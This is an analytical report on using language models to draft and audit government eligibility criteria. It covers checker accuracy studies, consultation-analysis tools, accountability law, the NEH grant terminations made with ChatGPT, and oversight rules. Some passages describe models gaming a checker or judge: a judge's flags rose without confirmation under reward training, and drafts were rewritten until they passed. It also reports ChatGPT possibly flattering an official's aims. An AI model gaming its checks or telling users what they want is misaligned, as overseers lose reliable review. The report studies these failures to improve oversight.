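The judge agreed with the people on 82 cases, or 39.6%. It flagged 77% of the cases and the people flagged 20%, so the two would agree on about 34% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.396 − 0.341) ÷ (1 − 0.341), or 0.084.

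The checker model's detection rate was 90%, but it also flagged 73% of the cases in which the people saw no violation. At those rates, a draft of 1,000 criteria with 50 faults would produce about 740 flags, of which 45 would be right. Checking them all would save officials little work compared with reading the whole draft.

Before the human labelling, the team had tested the judge only by asking it the same questions repeatedly. It gave the same label more than 90% of the time, although it was often wrong. On the confirmation rule, none of its flags was correct. That rule applies only when the assistant changes a booking, which it rarely did. A short program that looked for booking changes made without prior confirmation found none. Mishra and colleagues rescored their results with programs of this kind.

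The study covers four rules in one simulated setting and does not name the judge model, so it does not establish how common such failures are. However, it shows that an agency could easily mistake a checker's consistency for accuracy.

A test on a bank's loan applications had more encouraging results. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to turn Erste Bank's 50-page corporate lending policy into 36 rules. The model then checked 11 real loan applications against one rule at a time (396 checks). It marked 11 of the 13 known "policy exceptions", which are departures from the policy that the bank may allow but that staff must flag.

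The model detected 11 of the 13 cases, or 85%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 98%. One of the two misses is debatable, because the model identified the exception but marked the rule as satisfied on the grounds that the application had already disclosed it. In the other, the model could not determine whether a list of loan conditions belonged to the new loan or an earlier one.

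The model also found problems that human reviewers had overlooked, including missing collateral, which is the best reason to use such a checker. However, the 85% figure does not measure how often the model finds exceptions that people overlook, because people had already noticed all 13 known exceptions.

The false-alarm rate is unknown because an expert examined only selected findings. The model returned something other than "compliant" in 106 of the 396 checks. Voboril reports that the model tended to flag too much and considers that preferable to overlooking violations, but the airline study shows that this depends on how many flags are false.

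### Finding planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 texts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors, so the number of errors to find was known. The texts were a mixture of program code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. The same Claude model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 were each asked to find whatever was wrong.

Single reviews found between 20% of the errors, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 40%, for GPT-5.4. Pairs did better:

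| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in new sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from the second model's different view of the text. On the texts where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

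Omissions were among the harder errors to find. GPT-5.4 caught 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the missing required functions, which the other reviewers in that comparison caught 14–19% of the time. A checker with these detection rates would be much more likely to catch C3's wrong deadline than C2's lost exception.

Song's own list of limitations is long, and some of the items are serious:

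- The records of the Claude reviews contain no raw model output, so Song treats them as unverified. He excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files.
- A program matched the findings to the planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked its matches by hand. It could give credit for pointing at the right line with the wrong complaint.
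- The keywords were in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English, which may have lowered Claude's score.
- The comparison uses one of the better combinations of runs. Across all combinations, the mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and the Claude pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%.

The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The 65 errors that both members of the mixed pair missed are stronger evidence, although a fairer matching program might have counted a few of them as found.

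### Why the results differ

Detection rates in these studies range from 20% to 90%. The models and materials vary too much for a clean comparison, but three features of the set-up probably account for some of the difference.

A checker needs the source most when an error looks plausible. GPT-4o accepted more than twice as many correct references when it could read the full paper. In the bank study, most of the 25 "missing information" verdicts came from rules that referred to documents the model could not open. By contrast, withholding the original request from GPT-5.4 made almost no difference in Song's experiment, probably because a reviewer could spot many of the planted errors from the text alone. A checker can't spot the error in C3 that way, because "12 months" looks plausible without section 7.

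A narrow question also seems to help. The bank's checker examined one rule at a time, while Song's reviewers searched a whole text for anything wrong. But the airline judge failed even with a narrow question, the conversation and the booking records. It was asked to judge compliance, when the rule depended on a simple fact, whether a booking had changed. "Does C3 give the same number of months as section 7?" is a better question than "Does C3 comply with the statute?" To find omissions, the agency can take questions such as "Which criterion implements the exception in section 4(2)?" from the reverse-tracing table.

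The evidence on showing the checker the drafter's reasoning is weaker. Song scored reviews by F1, the harmonic mean of detection rate and precision (the share of flags that are right). Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed a text in the conversation that had produced it and 28.6% in a new session, a difference too small to mean much. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a new session. Starting a new session takes almost no effort, so an agency should do it anyway.

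None of these studies used legislation, though the bank's lending policy comes closest. The newest models tested were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Current models should do better, but an agency would have to test them on its own criteria to learn how much better.

### Dividing the work between programs, models and people

A sensible audit starts with programs, because they are inexpensive to run and their results are easy to confirm. They can look up each cited section, match quotations, compare numbers and run test cases. A checker model then sorts the remaining criteria, and officials read the ones it flags and a random sample of the ones it passes.

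Running programs before the checker changes the checker's results. Suppose programs catch 20 of the 50 faults in the draft of 1,000 and officials remove those criteria. If the checker's rates stay the same, it now flags 24 of the remaining 30 faults and the same 95 sound criteria, so only about one flag in five is correct. Its detection rate will probably fall too, because the programs have removed the wrong numbers and left the missing exceptions. An agency that plans to run programs first should measure its checker on the criteria that remain afterward.

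Officials also miss faults. If they recognise three quarters of the faults that the checker flags in the original example, the arrangement removes 30 faults instead of 40. They may also defer too readily to the checker (automation bias), which is a reason to give them the criterion and the statute first, and the checker's explanation only after they have formed a view.

The drafting model should not keep rewriting a flagged criterion until the checker passes it. If a faulty version has a 20% chance of passing each time, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five faulty versions will pass (1 − 0.8⁵). A model that works towards a checker's approval can also learn the checker's mistakes. Mishra and colleagues saw a related problem when they rewarded a model for conversations in which their judge found violations. With one training method, the judge's flags on the confirmation rule rose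 from 133 to 302, but the program that tested the same rule confirmed none of them.

### Estimating what the checker missed

Busy agencies are more likely to drop the random sample of passed criteria than any other part of this arrangement, because most of those criteria will be sound. But they cannot tell how many faults the checker missed by reviewing only the criteria it flagged.

In the original example, the checker passed 865 criteria, including ten faulty ones. A sample of 60 has roughly an even chance of containing none of the ten. Suppose officials instead examine 200 at random and find two faults. The estimate for all the passed criteria is:

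865 × 2 ÷ 200 ≈ 9 missed faults

Adding the 40 faults that officials confirmed among the flagged criteria gives about 49, so the checker's estimated detection rate is 40 ÷ 49, or 82%. This estimate is imprecise because two faults in a sample of 200 are compatible with between two and about 30 among the 865 unflagged criteria, which puts the detection rate between 57% and 95%. The agency has read 335 criteria, a third of the draft, and should add results from later drafts to narrow the range.

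The officials who examine the sample need to work from the statute, without seeing the checker's verdict. They should also choose the criteria at random, because a sample of the ones the checker was least confident about would never include its confident mistakes.

With enough labelled criteria, the agency can calibrate the checker, which means measuring its two rates and correcting for them. This gives an estimate of the fault rate in a new batch that nobody has read:

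b = (share flagged − f) ÷ (s − f) = (0.135 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05

The result is sensitive to the rates. If the false-alarm rate on the new batch is really 12%, the same 135 flags imply a fault rate of only 2.2%. The agency also cannot use the formula to identify which criteria are faulty.

An agency that uses two checkers and reads only the criteria on which they disagree would still need the sample, because both checkers can miss the same error. In Song's comparison, the Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews found 35 of the same errors, and one or the other found a further 50. Reading the disagreements would bring those 50 to an official's attention, but not the 65 that both reviews missed, which are cases of false agreement.

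The overlap between two checkers' findings is not a reliable guide to how many errors they missed either. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method estimates total errors by multiplying the number each checker found and dividing by the number both found. For Song's reviews that gives 56 × 64 ÷ 35, or about 102 errors, when there were 150. The method assumes that the reviews are independent and that all errors are equally easy to find, but both checkers tend to miss the hard ones. Estimating missed errors from a random sample of the criteria that both checkers passed does not require these assumptions.

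### Consultation analysis in the UK government

The UK government has published detailed evaluations of models and people working together on a related task, sorting the public's answers to consultations. In its tool Consult, a model proposes a list of themes, officials edit the list, and a model then assigns themes to each answer. There is no statute to check the results against, so the evaluations compare the tool with people.

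Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. In all, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers. In the main phase, they left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of answers, and the average F1 score between Consult and a reviewer was 0.816. In an earlier phase, pairs of reviewers checked the same answers, and the F1 score between them was 0.710. The evaluation concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

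That comparison favours Consult, because every reviewer started from its themes. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer, then one reviewer adds C and another adds D. Each reviewer has an F1 score of 0.8 against Consult but only 0.67 against the other reviewer, even though both found Consult's list incomplete. The median review took 19 seconds. That may have been enough for short answers, but at that speed some reviewers probably accepted themes they would not have chosen themselves. When reviewers made changes, they added almost three themes for every one they removed, so Consult's main fault was leaving themes out.

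The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tests a similar tool both in blind tests, where people analysed the answers without seeing the tool's output, and in live pilots, where people edited that output.

| Measure | Blind tests | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the human themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 for assigning themes to answers | 0.75 | 0.93 |
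| Raw agreement on assignments | 93% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa on assignments | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a first suggestion, probably explains part of the gap, and the evaluation acknowledges this risk. The rest may be due to other differences, since only one consultation appeared in both designs and some of the pilots used improved models. The blind results are still the safer guide to what the tool can do alone. The raw agreement of 93% is also less impressive than it sounds, because most themes are absent from most answers and two analysts therefore agree on many of them by default.

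Before the tool assigns themes to answers, the department has people read a random sample to look for missing themes, which took them one to five hours per 100 answers. The department treats a later check of the assignments as optional, partly because it reports each theme's frequency with a confidence interval. But those intervals show only how much the frequency would vary with a different sample of answers. They don't account for errors in the tool's assignments, so a tool that regularly overlooked a theme could produce a narrow interval around the wrong figure. The department could correct for this by having people assign themes to a sample of answers without seeing the tool's assignments.

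The department reasonably argues in its defence that consultation answers come from whoever chooses to reply. It tells staff to write "a dominant view was" instead of quoting exact percentages, and a few wrong assignments rarely change which view is dominant. Eligibility criteria can't tolerate errors in the same way, because one lost exception wrongly excludes every household it was meant to cover, however accurate the rest of the draft is.

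Press coverage of Consult has relied on looser comparisons. According to Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money*, the tool agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time on a review of the water industry, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. A tool that copied one of the groups would score 100% on the first measure. The Department for Transport cites a fairer result for the same review, F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against the human reviewers, still higher than the agreement between the groups.

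*Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (Horton, 2025) reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 answers for that review in about two hours, for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the output. If 22 hours is the total, that is about 1.6 seconds per answer, so the experts must have checked the themes or a sample, not every assignment.

Performance varies between consultations. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score of 0.76 on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, below the 0.816 for the disability benefits consultation. Each new consultation therefore needs its own human-labelled sample. A sample of 200 answers would take between two and ten hours to label if blind labelling takes about as long as the Department for Transport's theme reviews.

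## Responsibility when a public body relies on an AI draft

An agency can run all these checks and still adopt a bad criterion. Officials often reassure the public that a named person signed the draft, so someone is accountable. That word can mean any of three things:

- Answerability: someone has to give reasons for the decision.
- Liability: someone bears the consequences if the decision was unlawful.
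- Control: someone could have decided otherwise.

Suppose the chair of the grants board signs the four home-repair criteria, and the tenant with the damaged roof is refused a grant and appeals. The chair, or staff acting for the chair, will have to explain the refusal. If the tenant wins, the agency will have to reconsider her application and perhaps pay her costs. The signature therefore ensures that someone is answerable for the refusal and someone is liable for it, although the agency will normally pay, not the chair.

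The chair may not have had any control over the 12-month deadline. If the chair received 400 criteria the afternoon before the scheme opened, with no copy of the statute, they could have delayed the whole scheme but had no realistic chance of correcting C3.

An official's signature identifies whom an applicant can challenge, but it is weak evidence that a person chose the deadline, which is usually what agencies want it to prove.

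### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the chair's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system often absorbs the blame for its failure and so protects the system and its makers.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light on their control panel had misled them. The light showed that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, not that the valve had closed. An official who approves C3 because the draft has a section number beside it is in a similar position.

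Lawyers reply that public law has always held public bodies responsible for the work they delegate. Ministers do not write most of the decisions made in their names. In *Carltona* (1943), a case about the wartime requisition of a factory, the English Court of Appeal held that an official's decision counts as the minister's own. The US Supreme Court said in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that "the one who decides must hear", but it allowed assistants to sift and analyse the evidence first. On this view, a drafting model is another assistant, and the tenant can challenge "12 months" without first finding out whether a person or a model wrote it.

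The reply is right about the tenant's position but offers less to the official, who may still face discipline for a mistake that the agency's schedule made almost inevitable. It also leaves out a difference between a junior lawyer and a model. If a junior lawyer had drafted C3, a tribunal could ask where the figure came from, but a model asked the same question will only generate more text.

Courts also rarely examine control. When the *Morgan* litigation returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the justices said that judges should not probe an official's mental processes. A later ruling allows an exception on a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Judges therefore usually accept an official's signature without asking how the official reached the decision, and a case in which a judge did ask is worth following closely.

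### American Council of Learned Societies v. NEH

In early April 2025 the US government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grantees sued. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled in their favour in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

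In this case, people chose the policy criterion. ChatGPT did not draft it, but applied it to one grant at a time and wrote a reason for each result.

The people were Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created within the Executive Office of the President. Executive orders had required agencies to end funding connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), among other subjects. NEH staff had already rated the connection between those subjects and the grants made under President Biden as high, medium, low or "N/A" (not applicable).

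Fox looked for further grants to end among those marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and fit an explanation into fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

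Very little is needed to meet the test "relate at all". ChatGPT marked the restoration of Albany's oldest surviving Dutch colonial building as related, on the grounds that the work would celebrate Dutch colonial culture. It did the same for a scholarly edition of the laws of classical Rome, on the grounds that the edition would help people understand Roman history and law. It also marked a series of talks about Chinese American veterans as related, but not a reading programme for veterans in West Texas.

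Fox pasted these explanations word for word into the spreadsheets behind the final list. According to McMahon, DOGE marked 1,057 grants as related to DEI and ended them for that reason alone.

#### The acting chair's signature

Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the agency's chair. Michael McDonald, then the acting chair, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. On 1 April he emailed Fox that funding should continue wherever the stated rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, but he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an outside email account.

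McDonald later testified that he "was the final decider", but he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. McMahon did not accept his account and said his name on the letters was "a fig leaf".

In this case, answerability, liability and control fell almost entirely to different parties. McDonald had to answer questions under oath about decisions he had tried to change, and his agency had to withdraw the letters. Fox and Cavanaugh had control, but their names were not on the letters. They also had to testify, but only because the plaintiffs sued and the court insisted.

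#### Whether the classification was ChatGPT's or the government's

By McMahon's account, the government suggested that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. She answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could identify a case in which he had disagreed with a rationale and kept the grant.

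The opinion states more generally that when the government adopts a model's classifications as part of an official action, those classifications are the government's own for constitutional purposes. By the same logic, an agency that adopts C2 is responsible for C2, even if it can show that a model dropped the exception.

#### The legal grounds

The court gave three grounds for its decision:

- Freedom of speech. NEH grants pay for private scholarship, and the government may not withdraw them because it dislikes the views they seem to express or associates them with a previous president.
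- Equal protection. DOGE used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose grants. Fox agreed, for instance, that a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race".
- Lack of power. No statute allowed DOGE to end NEH grants.

The last ground does not depend on the use of AI, since a list DOGE had compiled by hand would have been just as unauthorised. The equal-protection finding also rests partly on Fox's keyword search for terms such as "Tribal" and "Gay". The ruling is therefore not a general judgment against using language models to review grants.

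The ruling also leaves open whether one sentence from ChatGPT can be an adequate reason for an agency's decision. The plaintiffs had argued that the terminations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, but McMahon did not decide that claim, because the other grounds led to the same remedy and recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on her power to hear it.

The court permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations and ordered it to rescind the letters, but did not order payment of the grants. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which still listed the case as ongoing in late August.

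#### What the prompts made provable

The government first gave the court 27 documents (23 by the Clearinghouse's count) and presented them as the complete record. None showed that keywords or AI had been used. In December 2025 the court ordered a proper search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

Because the plaintiffs had the prompt, they could prove exactly which test DOGE had applied, that the test did not define DEI, and that the model had seen only a short description of each project. The government admitted the prompt's wording. In the Hennepin County case, the court had no prompts, so the judge could only remark that the missing studies looked like the work of AI.

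Emails and testimony, rather than ChatGPT's prompts or output, established that DOGE had overruled the acting chair. The prompts also cannot explain why ChatGPT answered yes so often. McMahon thought that it might have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to end grants and supplied them to satisfy him. That is plausible, although ChatGPT sometimes answered no. An auditor could test the idea by running the same grant descriptions with a neutral question and a definition of DEI. The court did not need to settle this, because the government was responsible for the rationales once it had adopted them.

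### The duty to give reasons

The termination letter quoted in the opinion mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT. It told grantees that their projects no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and that NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. Grantees could not have learned from the letter how DOGE had picked which grants to terminate.

US administrative law requires an agency to examine the relevant data, connect the facts to its choice and deal with every important aspect of the problem. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The highway safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, then dropped the rule because most manufacturers were planning to fit belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary, largely because the agency had not explained why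 it did not simply require airbags.

For the home-repair grant, the agency therefore has to explain why older homes should come first. If the obvious alternative is to put the poorest households first, it should also explain why it rejected that option.

#### Reasons supplied afterwards

An agency cannot supply a missing explanation for its decision once it is in court. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the financial regulator had stopped a utility company's managers from profiting on shares they had bought during the company's reorganisation. The regulator based its order on earlier court rulings, but the Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support it. The regulator's lawyers offered other justifications, but the Court said it could uphold the order only on the grounds the regulator itself had given.

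The regulator then reconsidered the matter, reached the same result and gave new reasons based on its own experience. In 1947 the Court upheld that decision. An agency may therefore make a new decision with better reasons, but it may not add those reasons to the old one.

Suppose a household in a newer home challenges C4, and the agency's file contains no reason for putting older homes first. The agency's lawyer could quickly use a model to write a persuasive after-the-fact justification about ageing roofs, but a US court would disregard it. The agency could withdraw C4, consider the question properly and adopt the same priority order again, but it would still have to defend its earlier refusals without that justification.

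German law is more lenient. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority that failed to give reasons for an individual decision can supply them until the end of the last court stage that examines the facts. A separate provision lets it add to its reasons for a discretionary decision during the lawsuit, but only if it actually exercised discretion when it made the decision. These rules avoid repeating the procedure when a decision was sound but badly explained. They were safer, however, when an official had to think about a case for several days to write a convincing explanation, which AI can now draft without that work.

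#### Reasons that nobody held

The *Chenery* rule governs when an agency must give its reasons, so it does not stop the agency from having a model write them at the same time as the criterion, before anyone adopts either. The file will then look in order even if no official weighed a house's age against its owner's income.

The Supreme Court came closer to this problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The evidence showed that the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was contrived, so the Court rejected it. McMahon relied on that decision to explain why NEH's first 27 documents were not enough. An official may read a drafting model's reasons, test them and come to agree, so those reasons are not automatically contrived. But a challenger who suspects that nobody did so needs evidence from inside the agency. If the agency deletes its prompts after a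 week, as the US Transportation Department's policy generally requires, the best evidence may be gone before anyone asks for it.

### Rules on oversight, disclosure and records

Several governments have written rules about human oversight of AI. The main ones differ in what brings a system within their scope.

| Rule | Systems covered | Human oversight | Disclosure and records |
|---|---|---|---|
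| US: Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | "High-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety | Trained staff who can intervene; human review of appeals where appropriate | Testing and an impact assessment before use; a yearly public inventory of AI uses |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Systems that make, or help to make, administrative decisions about clients | A person must take the final decision at the two highest of four impact levels | A published impact assessment; notice and an explanation for those affected |
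| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses, including judging eligibility for essential public benefits | Competent, trained people with authority to override the system | Logs kept for at least six months; public bodies must register their use |
| UK: Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or deal with the public directly | None required; the body describes its own arrangements | A published record of what the tool does and how staff use it |

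A US agency has to test a high-impact system, train its users and stop using it if it does not comply, but the agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. A Canadian department has to complete a questionnaire that sets the system's impact level, publish the result and follow the rules for that level. A British department fills in a template, and anyone can read the answers online. This disclosure is useful, but it does not strengthen a weak review.

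The EU sets the most detailed duties, but most of them are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for listed uses, such as benefit eligibility, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

All four documents fit a program that assesses the tenant's application better than a model that drafts the criteria. If caseworkers apply C3 by hand, the Canadian directive probably does not cover the model that wrote it, because the model made no decision about a client. The EU list refers to systems intended to evaluate people's eligibility, so it probably does not cover the drafting model either. The US memorandum might cover it if officials relied on the draft as a principal basis for the scheme, and the British standard might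 also cover it. This is odd, because a faulty criterion can harm far more households than one faulty assessment.

The EU act also requires publishers to disclose that AI generated a text if it is published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Where this rule applies to a public body, a signature after a cursory review could be enough to remove the requirement. Readers would then not be told that AI wrote a text that had barely been checked, which is when the notice would be most useful to them.

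The American, Canadian and British documents are internal government policy, so an applicant probably cannot overturn a refusal merely because the agency broke one of them. The applicant would have to show that the decision also broke a statute or a general principle such as the duty to give reasons.

### Whether agencies should use models in rulemaking

The best argument for using AI to draft rules is that it could reduce delay. Agencies have to read and respond to every significant comment and keep thousands of pages of existing rules consistent, often with fewer staff than they had a few years ago. People who would benefit from a rule lose out while they wait. Machines are well suited to some of this work, such as finding errors that a person can confirm in seconds. In 2020 the US health department used a language-processing tool to find outdated cross-references and typing errors in its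 regulations, and then corrected them.

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that US law already has room for machine learning in rulemaking as long as people set its goals. Their argument predates today's language models but still answers the claim that any use of AI is an unlawful delegation. Using a model can also leave a better record than a meeting. The plaintiffs in the NEH case could quote the exact question that DOGE asked about each grant, which they could hardly have done if two officials had sorted the grants aloud in a closed room.

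The case against relying on an AI draft is strongest where the agency has to justify a choice. Writing reasons used to be slow, which was useful because an official who could not produce a decent argument for C4 might have dropped it. With a model, an official can quickly produce a decent argument for a good or a bad criterion. Officials may also ask a leading question, as Fox did, and treat the answers as findings. And checking the draft can use up the time saved in writing it.

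These arguments concern different tasks, so they do not really conflict. An agency has good reason to use a model for cross-references, sorting comments and first drafts that a lawyer can compare with a short statute. It has much less reason to let a model write the justification for a contested priority before officials have discussed that priority. If it does, it should at least record what the officials thought before the model wrote the draft.

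### Contractors

A public body may also unknowingly receive an AI draft from a consultant. The best-known example is Deloitte's review for the Australian government, which contained fabricated references. The review was itself meant to be a kind of audit, examining the computer system that penalises jobseekers for missing their obligations.

Deloitte's partial refund is a clear case of liability, but only to the department. The refund did nothing for jobseekers, who had an interest in a reliable review but no contract with Deloitte. The department remained answerable for the report it had published. It also had some control, because it could have looked up the references before accepting the work, as an academic later did without pay.

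The chain of responsibility can also include the AI vendor. Deloitte used an OpenAI model, and under OpenAI's terms of use, customers must evaluate output for accuracy before they rely on it. The vendor can therefore point to the consultant's duty to check, and the consultant can point to that of the department that accepted the report. Contractual liability depends on the contract's terms, so an agency should settle these matters before the work begins. It could require the consultant to disclose any use of AI, keep the prompts and sources, hand them over on request and correct faults at no charge.

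US environmental law offers a sensible model for holding the agency responsible. Since 2023 it has expressly let a project's sponsor prepare the environmental impact statement, but the agency must evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for its contents. A similar clause for AI-assisted criteria would rule out the excuse that a supplier wrote them, but it would not ensure that the agency evaluated them well.

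An agency that buys a model directly also needs information that only the vendor has. An OMB memorandum of December 2025, M-26-04, directs US agencies to obtain documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a model card, which describes a model's design and limits. These documents help an agency choose a product, but it still needs its own logs to explain one faulty deadline.

### Who outside the body can obtain the records and test them

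The NEH plaintiffs obtained the prompts through a lawsuit they filed in May 2025. The government did not produce most of the documents until January 2026. It withheld 96 documents as privileged until the court ordered their release, according to the Clearinghouse. The plaintiffs also alleged that officials had failed to preserve messages on Signal, an app that can delete them automatically. McMahon assumed for the sake of argument that some messages were lost but refused to impose penalties, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the loss harmed their case or that anyone had meant to deprive them of evidence.

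Once the material was in court, the public could see much of it. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) links to discovery records released on 6 March. Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that later that month the judge allowed the plaintiffs to repost videos of the DOGE staff's testimony because the videos showed public officials acting in their official capacities.

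Most applicants for a home-repair grant cannot afford such a case. A freedom-of-information request is cheaper and sometimes works. In 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used a request to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. Drafts are harder to obtain under US law, because agencies can withhold internal documents from their deliberations before a decision, and prompts for a proposed rule may well qualify. A vendor can also object that its system instructions are trade secrets.

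Public auditors have stronger powers. The US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, has a statutory right to see agency records. Canada's directive requires departments to secure the right to access and test a supplier's system for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outside parties examine it. Under the EU act, bodies that protect fundamental rights will be able to request a high-risk system's documentation and, if that is not enough, ask the market regulator to have the system tested.

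Anyone can read Fox's question in the court's opinion, but testing it on a current version of ChatGPT would reveal little about the model that Fox used in 2025.

The tenant with the damaged roof doesn't need any of this for her own appeal, since the statute and the published criteria are enough to show that C2 and C3 are wrong. But she has no way to find out whether the same prompt has also shortened deadlines in the agency's other schemes. If the agency had kept the logs, an auditor with access to them could find out in an afternoon.
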